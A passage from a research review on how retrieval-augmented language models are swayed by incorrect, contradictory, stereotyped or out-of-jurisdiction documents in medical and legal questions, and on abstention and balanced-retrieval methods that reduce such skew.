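A system could limit the harm from bad evidence by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The simplest warning sign would be low confidence, meaning that the model gives its chosen answer a low probability. Han and colleagues tested how well confidence matches accuracy using expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

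ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

Zero is ideal. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

| Pages in the prompt | Mean ECE | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 66.5% |
| Correct page only | 0.057 | 81.3% |
| Incorrect page only | 0.456 | 47.7% |
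| Both, correct page first | 0.084 | 75.4% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 0.168 | 65.4% |

When the models had only the incorrect page, their accuracy was 42.5%, but their average confidence could have been as high as 88%. Their confidence was also slightly worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so withholding the least confident answers lowered accuracy on the remaining questions by 1 or 2 points.

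Conflicting evidence also did not reliably make the models less certain. When the researchers placed a correct page ahead of the incorrect one, four of the six models became more certain on average.

Han and colleagues therefore proposed a conflict-aware abstention score, which combines confidence with a separate estimate of risk:

s(x) = (1 − α) × c(x) − α × r(x)

Here c(x) is the model's confidence in its answer to question x, and r(x) is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong but has confidence above 0.7. A small statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, estimates r from the generator's uncertainty and from embeddings of the question and documents. The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and declines the rest.

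Suppose a model is 95% confident in one answer, but the estimated risk is 0.7. With confidence and risk each weighted by 0.5, that answer scores 0.475 − 0.35 = 0.125. Another answer with 80% confidence and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The system would rank the second answer first, although the model is less sure of it.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the score gained over using confidence alone, averaged over the six models.

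| Share of questions the system aimed to answer | Incorrect page only | Both, incorrect page first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| 50% | +20.4 | +10.4 |
| 25% | +33.4 | +14.4 |

These gains are large, but they start from a low base. With only the incorrect page and a target of answering a quarter of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 30.4% using confidence alone to 63.6%, which still left more than a third of its answers wrong.

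The method would also be hard to use in practice. The researchers trained a separate risk estimator for each condition, using labelled examples from that condition, but a working system isn't told whether its only document is wrong. When they trained the estimator to predict drops in confidence instead of known errors, it was worse than plain confidence at identifying wrong answers. The competitions also set only a few dozen questions a year, so many of the 920 items probably repeat a question with different pages, and the estimator may have seen some of the test questions during training.

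Declining to answer also has a downside for users, since the system may refuse the disputed questions on which they most need a summary of the evidence. Han and colleagues suggest that future systems could first rewrite conflicting documents into a single text that describes the disagreement, but they did not test this.

### Old and contradictory research abstracts

Contradictions in the medical literature are usually subtler than the dispute over vaping. Two trials may have conflicting results because they used different doses or enrolled different patients. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of conflict in *When Evidence Contradicts*, using PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They took six standard questions, such as whether a medicine has side effects, from the patient leaflets of Australia's medicines regulator. They asked these questions about 1,476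 medicines and found abstracts for 1,074.

Five models answered each question from a set of five abstracts. The set contained either the abstracts that best matched the question, those that most contradicted the other available abstracts, or those that least contradicted them. Each answer's ROUGE-1 score measured how many words it shared with the regulator's leaflet. The average score was 0.131 for the best matches, 0.118 for the least contradictory sets and 0.114 for the most contradictory.

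Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the word-overlap score by 18.2%, but the scores they list for the five models fall by only about 13%. Most of this drop probably comes from using abstracts that matched the question less well, because even the least contradictory sets scored 9% below the best matches. The most contradictory sets scored only 3.5% below the least contradictory ones. Word overlap is also a poor test of safety, since an answer with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the correct one.

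The study's abstracts span a range of dates, but none of its three conditions isolated old ones, so it provides limited evidence about outdated sources. Its method of choosing the best matches also gave newer abstracts a bonus, which mixed relevance with recency. The share of abstracts with high contradiction scores rose after 2000 and reached about half or more for those published since 2010. Limiting a search to recent papers may remove abandoned advice, such as the old kidney formula, but it won't remove disagreement.

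### Stereotyped documents and ordinary ones

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* tested how models handle stereotyped documents when no medical facts are involved. The prompt warned the models that documents might contain stereotypes, but they often amplified the documents' bias anyway, even when they showed little bias without retrieval. More specific instructions to weigh both sides might work better than this general warning.

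In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that biased answers appeared when only 20% of the documents in a collection were unfair. Removing bias about the best-known traits, such as race and gender, didn't fully prevent biased answers about them, because documents biased about other traits, such as nationality, still affected those answers.

Hu and colleagues found that retrieved text made the models less fair even when the researchers had removed all the biases they tested for from the document collection. Many of the test questions don't contain enough information to identify the right person, so the fair answer is "I do not know". Retrieved text made the models more confident in choosing a definite answer, and some of those answers contained bias that the generator had introduced.

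The same thing could happen in medicine when the evidence doesn't cover the patient. A model might correctly answer "I don't know" when asked whether a drug is safe for a frail 85-year-old, then answer confidently when given five abstracts about younger people. Nobody has shown this in these experiments. The documents also came from the same datasets as the test questions, so they matched the questions more closely than most real documents would.

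In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used ordinary web pages and Wikipedia articles instead of specially slanted text. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped sentences. The table gives the share each model agreed with, using web pages retrieved by BM25 and by the embedding model Contriever.

| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever |
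|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three smallest models worse and the other four better. The pattern was similar with Wikipedia, except that BM25 slightly improved Mistral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models are less able to recognise and correct bias in retrieved text. This could matter to hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep patient data private.

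However, every sentence in the test was a stereotype, so the right answer was always "no". A small model that started answering "yes" to everything once its prompt got longer would therefore get the same result as one that had picked up bias from the web pages. Adding harmless sentences for which the right answer is "yes" would distinguish the two.

### Why average accuracy may barely change

Although a single page can halve a model's accuracy, retrieval usually has little effect on ordinary medical tests. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of biomedical questions, using four retrieval methods and four collections. Retrieval usually changed the results by only 1 or 2 points. It made little difference whether the passages came from PubMed or from Yahoo Answers, a website where members of the public answered each other's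 questions.

Smaller models lost more on multiple-choice questions. Mistral 7B fell from 75.7% without retrieval to between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection. Even the largest of these drops, 7.1 points, is far smaller than the 40-point fall that a single incorrect page caused in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

One reason for the difference is that the controlled experiments used documents that directly supported or contradicted the answer. An ordinary search often returns passages that do neither, as the experts' review of retrieved medical passages showed. Large effects on a few questions can also cancel out. Suppose a search finds a decisive correct document for 30% of questions, a decisive incorrect one for 5% and nothing decisive for the rest. With the average effects that Han and colleagues measured, the overall change in accuracy would be:

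(0.30 × 9.2) − (0.05 × 39.9) = +0.8 points

The average would hardly move, yet users who got the incorrect document would be right 40 percentage points less often.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found direct evidence that irrelevant text can hide the benefit of good documents. They selected 100 research questions for which every retrieval method had found relevant text, then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents added. These are the results with BM25:

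| Model | No retrieval | Relevant documents | Relevant documents plus 20 unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The relevant documents helped both Llama models considerably, but the unrelated ones hurt them by more than the relevant ones had helped. The two Qwen models did not improve with relevant documents. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but the effect of the unrelated documents was consistent across all five models.

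Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the models' weak use of evidence, though they acknowledge they did not measure this directly. Their results are compatible with the controlled experiments if models are easy to influence but poor at choosing which text to rely on. A model can follow a clear false statement when the prompt contains no other document, and still fail to find a useful sentence among 20 irrelevant pages.

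Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in emphasis, such as an answer that stresses the benefits of one reasonable treatment and the risks of another. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence that answers to disputed questions stay balanced when the model uses retrieval.

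## Skewed precedents and sources in legal answers

Few experiments directly measure whether legal RAG systems favour one gender, race, party or legal viewpoint. Most legal studies test whether a system finds the right document or states the law correctly. These studies are still relevant to bias, because a system that chooses cases by their wording may repeatedly choose cases from the wrong state or court, or cases that the same side won.

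### Tests of gender, race and party

One of the closest experiments used human readers instead of an AI system. In *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024) asked 72 people in China with training in criminal law to act as judges in an assault case, an arson case and an embezzlement case. For each crime, participants read six similar past cases, then chose a prison sentence. The researchers edited the defendants' genders so that men received the lighter sentences in some sets of past cases and the heavier ones in others.

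The skewed cases had no significant effect. Participants gave a male embezzler an average of 128 months after reading cases that treated men leniently and 116 months after reading cases that treated men harshly, the opposite of what would happen if they had imitated the cases. But each group had only 11 to 13 people, who disagreed widely about the right sentence. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in the embezzlement case only if it was about 29 months or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need not worry about this kind of skew, but the experiment is too small to support that conclusion.

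*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a system that helps courts check debt lawsuits before ruling against a defendant who never responded. The researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names typical of men and women from four racial groups. Accuracy differed by at most 0.76 percentage points between groups, and a further test ruled out average differences of more than 2 points. The finding is narrow because the tool checks factual requirements and quotes its evidence, which leaves less room for bias than weighing precedents does. The test also left other clues to race, such as addresses, unchanged.

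On bias between parties, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had models summarise cases for different readers. Summaries for defence lawyers included facts that helped the defendant slightly more often than facts that hurt, by 1.2 percentage points with GPT-4o and 4.1 with DeepSeek. In summaries for prosecutors, the same gap was 0.1 and 1.9 points. On legal viewpoints, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bignotti and Camassa, who found that GPT-4 can systematically favour particular readings of a constitution in hard cases. None of these experiments gave a model a skewed set of court precedents and measured the effect on its answer.

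### Why a similar case may carry no authority

A retriever can find a case that closely matches the question but is not binding. Suppose the former employee with the noncompete clause worked as a hairdresser. The retriever might return a trial judge's ruling about another hairdresser, which other judges would not have to follow. A leading case from their own state's supreme court would bind them even if it concerned a software engineer, but a ruling from another state's supreme court would not.

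An overruled decision can match a question as well as a current one. The opinion that overruled it may also restate the old rule before rejecting it. A search for the rule can therefore return both opinions, or a passage from the newer one that describes the old rule.

Lawyers also distinguish a holding, which is the court's ruling on a point it had to decide, from a statement the judgment only mentions. A judgment may contain the sentence "a reasonable noncompete clause is enforceable" because the court ruled so, because the employer's lawyer argued it or because a dissenting judge believed it. Once the system has split the judgment into passages, the passage containing that sentence may not show whose position it states.

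De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that better similarity scores cannot solve these problems. A rule's validity depends on official acts such as enactment, repeal and overruling, so a system needs a record of those acts. It also needs the structure of each document. For instance, one item in Brazil's constitution names religious organisations and temples, but the rule that governments may not tax them appears only in the text above it. If a retriever returns the item alone, the generator receives the list without the rule.

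Amendments also cause difficulty because they often state only the new wording. To reconstruct a statute's wording on a past date, a system has to apply each amendment in order, and a law may take effect long after its publication. Sometimes a court undermines an earlier decision without saying so. De Martim recommends that systems flag such cases for a person to interpret. The argument is theoretical and mainly concerns legislation, and de Martim did not compare working systems.

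Developers can make the search follow legal reasoning more closely. In *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval*, Arulanandam and de Silva (2026) used a language model to divide judgments into facts, issues, decision and reasoning, then compared each part with the matching part of the query. The top result was correct for 30.5% of 312 queries, compared with 26.6% for a similar search of whole documents. The gain was 12 queries, and the researchers had tuned the system on the same data. The top ten results contained slightly fewer of the relevant cases than those of a plain BM25 search. The system also labels which party each case supports but does not yet use those labels in ranking.

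### Passages from the wrong document

Legal documents often share standard wording, which makes them easy to confuse. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often this misleads a search:

Document-level retrieval mismatch = retrieved passages from the wrong document ÷ all retrieved passages

In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, the mismatch was over 95%. When the researchers asked about an agreement with a company called Evelozcity, the top result was the heading of another company's agreement. The system had cut the documents into passages of about 500 characters, and a passage that short may not name the parties.

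Reuter and colleagues then had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters and attached the summary to every passage from it. This roughly halved the mismatch. Two legal experts helped design more detailed summaries that highlighted how each agreement differed from the others, but these did no better overall. In the Evelozcity example, they led the search to the right agreement, but to its standard introduction instead of the relevant part.

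The study covered contracts and privacy policies and did not test the final answers. For court judgments, a short label giving the court, state and date might help in the same way.

### Benchmarks for legal retrieval

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested complete RAG systems on Canadian case law. Gemini wrote questions based on real decisions, and law students and a paralegal answered 532 of them. Most of the 46 search methods compared used embeddings. The top ten results from plain BM25 included only 19.3% of the reference cases, which are the cases the experts had relied on. The table shows the best search method for each of three model families and the answers that a model from the same family then wrote.

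| | Gemini | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cases found in the top ten | 45.6% | 43.1% | 40.6% |
| Claims supported by the retrieved cases | 76.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Claims that matched the expert's answer | 43.3% | 49.1% | 42.0% |
| Claims that matched when the model received only reference cases | 58.1% | 62.8% | 57.9% |

Restricting the search to the reference cases raised agreement with the experts by 14 to 16 points, but the share of claims supported by the documents rose by only 2 to 5 points. The models therefore followed other cases almost as closely as the reference cases, and checking an answer only against its sources would miss most of the difference in agreement. Some of that difference may not be error, since several sets of cases can support a sound answer. Experts who reviewed the results for 30 questions judged some cases outside the reference set relevant.

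A retrieved case can also match the wording of a question but reverse the roles. One user asked what happens to an ex-partner who keeps entering the user's home after being told to leave. Two of the systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the suspect's trailer without permission.

The benchmark provides some direct evidence on unequal treatment. The basic systems always ranked documents better for questions written in a lawyer's style than for those in everyday language. Reranking and repeated searches narrowed this gap. Results also varied by province, though worse retrieval did not always mean worse answers. The Gemma system found 45.8% of the reference cases for Ontario and 35.1% for British Columbia, but its answers for British Columbia agreed with the experts slightly more often.

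The researchers largely ignored the dates of cases and the rank of the courts. A system could therefore score well with a trial ruling that a higher court had since rejected. Other benchmarks have a related weakness because they treat citations as proof of relevance. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) criticises one such benchmark, which paired the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases with whatever cases and statutes the lawyers had cited. Lawyers also cite cases to argue against them, so a citation alone does not show that a case supports an answer.

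Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,853 yes-or-no questions about US state housing statutes for *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. The questions shared few words with the statutes that answered them. BM25 found at least one correct statute in its top ten results for 40.8% of questions, and the embedding model E5-large-v2 for 50.6%. When a language model first reasoned about which legal rules might apply and the search included that reasoning, BM25 improved by 10.3 points and E5-large-v2 by 2.2. Retrieved statutes raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 23.5 points.

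Those gains show that retrieval can greatly improve legal answers. However, Zheng and colleagues limited every search to the correct state, so their results exclude errors caused by retrieving another state's law.

### Commercial research tools

Early tests of legal chatbots did not involve retrieval. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked language models about real US federal cases and found that they gave false answers at least 58% of the time. The models made more mistakes about lower courts than about the Supreme Court, and more about obscure cases than about prominent ones, so they would have been least reliable for people whose disputes depended on little-known local rulings.

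*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that search legal databases, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, on over 200 questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the others, and answered only 42% of questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, so a tool can have a lower hallucination rate partly because it answers fewer questions.

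These results are now mainly historical because the models behind such tools have improved greatly since early 2024. The typical error may also have changed. De Martim argues that older chatbots invented cases, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or missing essential context. Such errors are harder to catch because the citation leads to a real case.

Recent systems still make unsupported claims. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8% to 29% of the claims in their systems' answers were hallucinations. The lower figure comes from a manual check of a few dozen claims, while the upper figure counts every claim the documents did not support. Both figures count individual claims instead of whole answers, so they can't show whether systems have improved since the 2024 test.

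### Errors that depend on where the user lives

A generator may also describe the law of some places more accurately than others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit and asked three models from late 2024 to name and summarise a law that applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked each summary against the law.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
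|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |

Housing questions had the highest error rate, at 65% across the three cities. The models cited the New South Wales law on renting a home 32 times and never summarised it without an error, although some of those errors may have been as small as a wrong subsection. They did better on Australia's national employment law, with errors in 39% of summaries. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because less text about them exists online, but they did not test this.

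Newer models still sometimes give one state's rules in answer to a question about another. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The 153 questions covered three limits in every state and the District of Columbia, and each model answered each question twice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times for 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit for infants when asked about New Mexico.

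Feng's strictest counts of confusion between states were 15 and 8. Counting every wrong answer that equals some other state's limit gives 47 and 37, but this exaggerates the problem because many of those answers also matched an old limit from the correct state, or its current limit calculated in another way.

Neither study used retrieval, which could correct many of these errors. But a model that gets a state's rule wrong on its own may also fail to detect that a retrieved passage comes from another jurisdiction. Users add to the risk when they don't say where they live. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* reports that chatbots infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can get it wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark covering China, Germany and California, includes confusion between jurisdictions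 as one of its standard types of wrong answer.

### How past decisions influence a new one

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests how models use the outcomes and facts of similar past cases. The models decided refund, warranty and claim requests under nine policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty. Eight of the policies are consumer policies and one covers tax penalties. None of the requests is a court case.

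The researchers wrote 310 requests and kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in 25% to 75% of trial runs. For each one, they wrote near-copies with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly required approval in some and denial in others. The model then decided the original request alongside three of these near-copies, presented as past cases. The researchers could change the recorded outcomes while keeping the facts the same, or change the facts and show no outcomes.

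An Airbnb guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. With no past cases to consult, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs. It never approved the request when shown three weaker complaints marked as denied, and always did when the same complaints were marked as approved.

The facts had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek approved the request in all six runs beside the weak complaints and in none beside strong ones, such as a home with no running water. Over all 65 requests, its approval rates were:

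| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Facts called for approval | Facts called for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing only the past cases' outcomes from denied to approved raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. When the past cases had the correct outcomes, the two effects largely cancelled out. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests when shown correctly approved cases and 32.1% when shown correctly denied ones. It approved 51.5% without any past cases, so even correct precedents made it stricter on close cases.

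Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude and three GPT models. They also used a second set of near-copies, which changed only the detail that made the request a close call. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with the second set's results after the slash.

| Model | Outcomes changed from denied to approved | Facts changed from favouring denial to favouring approval |
|---|---|---|
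| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 / +51.9 | −23.8 / −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 / +2.3 | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not follow the recorded outcomes, and neither did the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra. With the second set of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol moved significantly away from those outcomes. In the same set, approved outcomes made Claude Opus 5.5 more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20, and these changes partly cancelled out in its average.

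All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when shown past cases whose facts favoured approval than when shown cases whose facts favoured denial. The gap ranged from 13 to 41 points. A model may infer from a strong past case what the new request lacks, or the strong case may raise its standard for approval. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

The researchers also tested two instructions on DeepSeek. Warning the model that some past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria are decisive reduced the effect of the outcomes from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points.

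In the retrieval test, BM25 retrieved three past cases for each request from a store of 780. Reversing every outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. Most of the retrieved cases were near-copies of the request, which a real archive might not contain. Without the near-copies, the shift was 15.6 points. Yao and colleagues detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

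But on 39 requests that human reviewers had also decided, adding retrieved cases with correct outcomes lowered agreement with the reviewers by 19.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The policies rarely settled these requests, so the reviewers' answers were judgement calls.

These results don't transfer directly to courts. Following the recorded outcome is a fault under a written refund policy, because an earlier mistake is no reason to repeat it, but a court may have to follow a binding precedent with nearly identical facts. The effect of the earlier case's facts would be a problem in both settings. For example, a model might wrongly take a tenant's victory in an extreme case as evidence that a tenant with a milder complaint should lose.

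### A tenant's question answered from another state

A hypothetical example shows how these problems could combine. A tenant in State A has had no heating for six weeks and asks whether they can withhold rent. A 2019 statute in State A allows this after written notice. State B has no such statute, and its courts usually side with landlords.

The corpus contains 300 passages from decisions on withheld rent, each from a different case. Only 60 come from State A, perhaps because State B's courts publish more of their decisions. Landlords won 20 of the State A cases, all decided before the statute.

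| Passages | For the tenant | For the landlord | Landlord's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 88 | 212 | 71% |
| Top ten | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| State A only | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| State A since the statute | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The tenant mentions State A, but few of the passages include the name of their state. The retriever matches words such as "heating" and "withhold rent", and nine of its ten results come from State B. The system tells the tenant to keep paying in 19 of 20 answers to the same question.

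Compared with the whole corpus, the ranking added 9 percentage points of skew towards the landlord and the generator added 15. Those figures greatly understate the error, because none of the current decisions from the tenant's state favours the landlord. Most of the skew was already in the corpus, in decisions that don't apply to this tenant.

The answer could still look well supported, with accurate quotations from a State B appeals court. Choosing five passages for each side would not fix the answer, because the question is settled. Limiting the search to State A would help, but a third of those passages describe the old law, so the system also needs information about the statute and its date.

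Even the right precedents could mislead the generator. If the tenants who won in State A had gone a whole winter without heating, six weeks without it might seem minor, as ten minutes of hot water did beside a home with no running water. Confusing the states in the other direction could do more harm, because a tenant in State B who relied on State A's statute and stopped paying rent could face eviction.

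## Diverse and balanced retrieval

Diverse retrieval means choosing documents for variety of content, group or stance as well as for relevance. It takes effect before the generator receives any documents, so it can reduce amplification at the ranking stage. A developer can also use it to offset a skew in the corpus or the generator. The methods differ mainly in the kind of variety they add, and adding one kind may leave another kind of skew in place.

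### Variety of content

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard way to diversify search results, picks documents one at a time. Each pick should match the question without repeating the documents already picked:

MMR(d) = λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, dⱼ)

Sim is usually cosine similarity, and the maximum runs over the documents dⱼ that the system has already chosen. When λ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary ranking. Lower values penalise repetition more heavily.

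Suppose a patient asks whether surgery works better than physiotherapy for torn knee cartilage, and the system can forward only two of three documents. With λ set to 0.5, it picks the best match first and then scores the other two.

| Document | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the first pick | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report: surgery worked better | 0.90 | – | Picked first |
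| Trial report: surgery worked no better | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Surgeon's leaflet recommending surgery | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

MMR picks the leaflet, so both selected documents favour surgery. The ordinary ranking would have returned the two trial reports, one supporting each side. Reports of similar trials share most of their vocabulary whatever they conclude, so MMR penalises the opposing report as redundant. In this example, it would select that report only if λ were above about 0.81.

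MMR does poorly on this example, but one-sided search results are often repetitive too. In those cases, removing the repetition also makes room for evidence from the other side.

### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues compared MMR with a rule that controls stance directly. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription and whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. These questions are about policy rather than how to treat a patient.

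To create a skew of known size, the researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection, all supporting the claim in the question in one version and all opposing it in the other. At the highest level tested, the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents arguing for or against each topic.

The quota rule then chose five documents for each question:

1. Retrieve 50 documents and have a small language model label the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
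2. Take the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
3. If any category is short, look for more documents of that kind down to rank 50.
4. If places are still empty, fill them by rank regardless of stance.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer from the five documents, and another model labelled the answer's stance. In some tests, the prompt also included a warning that the documents might be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side evenly. The table gives the stance scores at the 18.9% level. A score of 0 means that supporting and opposing answers cancel out.

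| How the system chose and presented five documents | Added documents support the claim | Added documents oppose the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by rank | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR from the top 20 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Top five, with the balancing instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota, with the balancing instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

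MMR removed about half of the skew in each direction, so varied content helps. The quota did clearly better than MMR when the added documents opposed the claim, but when they supported it, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Random choice was much less effective, because a random sample of a skewed list is usually skewed too.

The instruction alone removed 31% of the skew in one direction and 10% in the other. A generator can't balance its answer with arguments that are missing from its input. Once the quota had supplied arguments for both sides, the same instruction removed most of the remaining skew.

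The number of added documents selected doesn't explain these results. When those documents opposed the claim, MMR selected fewer of them than the quota did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), yet the answers leaned further against the claim with MMR. The other documents in the set of five also affect the answers, and only the quota controlled their stance.

The quota without the instruction left a slight lean towards support in all eight versions of the collection, which covered four levels of skew in each direction. That pattern suggests a lean in the generator or in the model that judged the answers. If so, balancing the documents can't fully remove it.

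The full method, with quota and instruction, also worked with four other generators. When the added documents supported the claim, their scores fell from a range of +0.318 to +0.495 without the method to between +0.045 and +0.063 with it. The evidence was weaker for mild skews. At a share of 6.4%, the original scores were only +0.115 and −0.129, and the improvement was not statistically significant in either direction.

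Because answers that favour opposite sides can cancel out in the stance score, the researchers also checked individual answers. On the collection without added documents, a judging model rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments, and the full method raised the average from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two human raters each compared 50 pairs of answers and, on average, also preferred the full method's coverage. Ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed. Labelling 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer.

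### When the labels are wrong or a side is missing

The quota depends on a classifier to identify which side a document is on. The classifier that Yang and colleagues trained labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly. But each question had a set of five documents, so 23% to 31% of questions, depending on the collection, had at least one that was mislabelled.

For one question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by criticizing online voting, and the classifier mistook their negative tone for opposition. The system recorded the set as balanced, but four of its five documents supported the machines and none opposed them. Medical writing can lead to the same error, since a paper may argue for one blood-pressure drug by listing the side effects of another.

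The question about birth control failed for a different reason. None of the top 50 documents was neutral, so the system filled the last place with a third supporting document. Such shortages affected only 10 of 420 cases, but they would probably be more common for rare diseases or for legal points that few courts in a state have decided.

A quota also does not account for the strength of each document. An opinion column counts as much as a review of 30 trials, and two reports of the same trial can fill both slots for one side.

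### Sampling documents in proportion to their scores

Fair ranking is an older line of research that tries to give equally useful documents equal exposure. An ordinary retriever returns the same top five every time, so a document ranked sixth by a tiny margin never reaches the generator. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, replaced this fixed list with weighted random draws. The system picks documents one after another, and the chance of picking document d next is:

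P(d) = exp(s(d)^α) ÷ Σ exp(s(d′)^α)

Here s(d) is the document's retrieval score, rescaled to between 1 and 2, and the sum runs over all documents not yet picked. The parameter α controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At α = 1, a document that scores 2.0 is only 1.1 times as likely to be picked next as one that scores 1.9. At α = 4 it is 19 times as likely, and at α = 8 the lower-scoring document has almost no chance of being picked before the other.

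The researchers tested 12 combinations of retriever and generator on seven tasks that tailor text to a user's history. Mild randomness usually did not lower quality. All 12 systems did at least as well as with the fixed ranking on a task using news articles, and eight did on a task using academic papers. Nearly uniform sampling lowered quality for every system on both tasks. The document collections also suited random selection, since about 31% of the items in the news task were useful. In a medical corpus of millions of passages, a nearly uniform draw would return almost nothing relevant.

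Equal exposure is fair between individual documents, but not necessarily between patient groups or sides of a dispute. If eight of ten equally useful documents favour surgery, those eight together get 80% of the exposure. Equal exposure can therefore reduce skew that the ranking adds, but not skew already in the corpus.

Its fairness also holds only on average over many requests. A patient who asks once may get a lopsided set of documents by chance, and a second patient with the same question may get a different answer. Hospitals that need to reproduce and audit answers would have to record the documents drawn each time.

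### Sampling from hospital records

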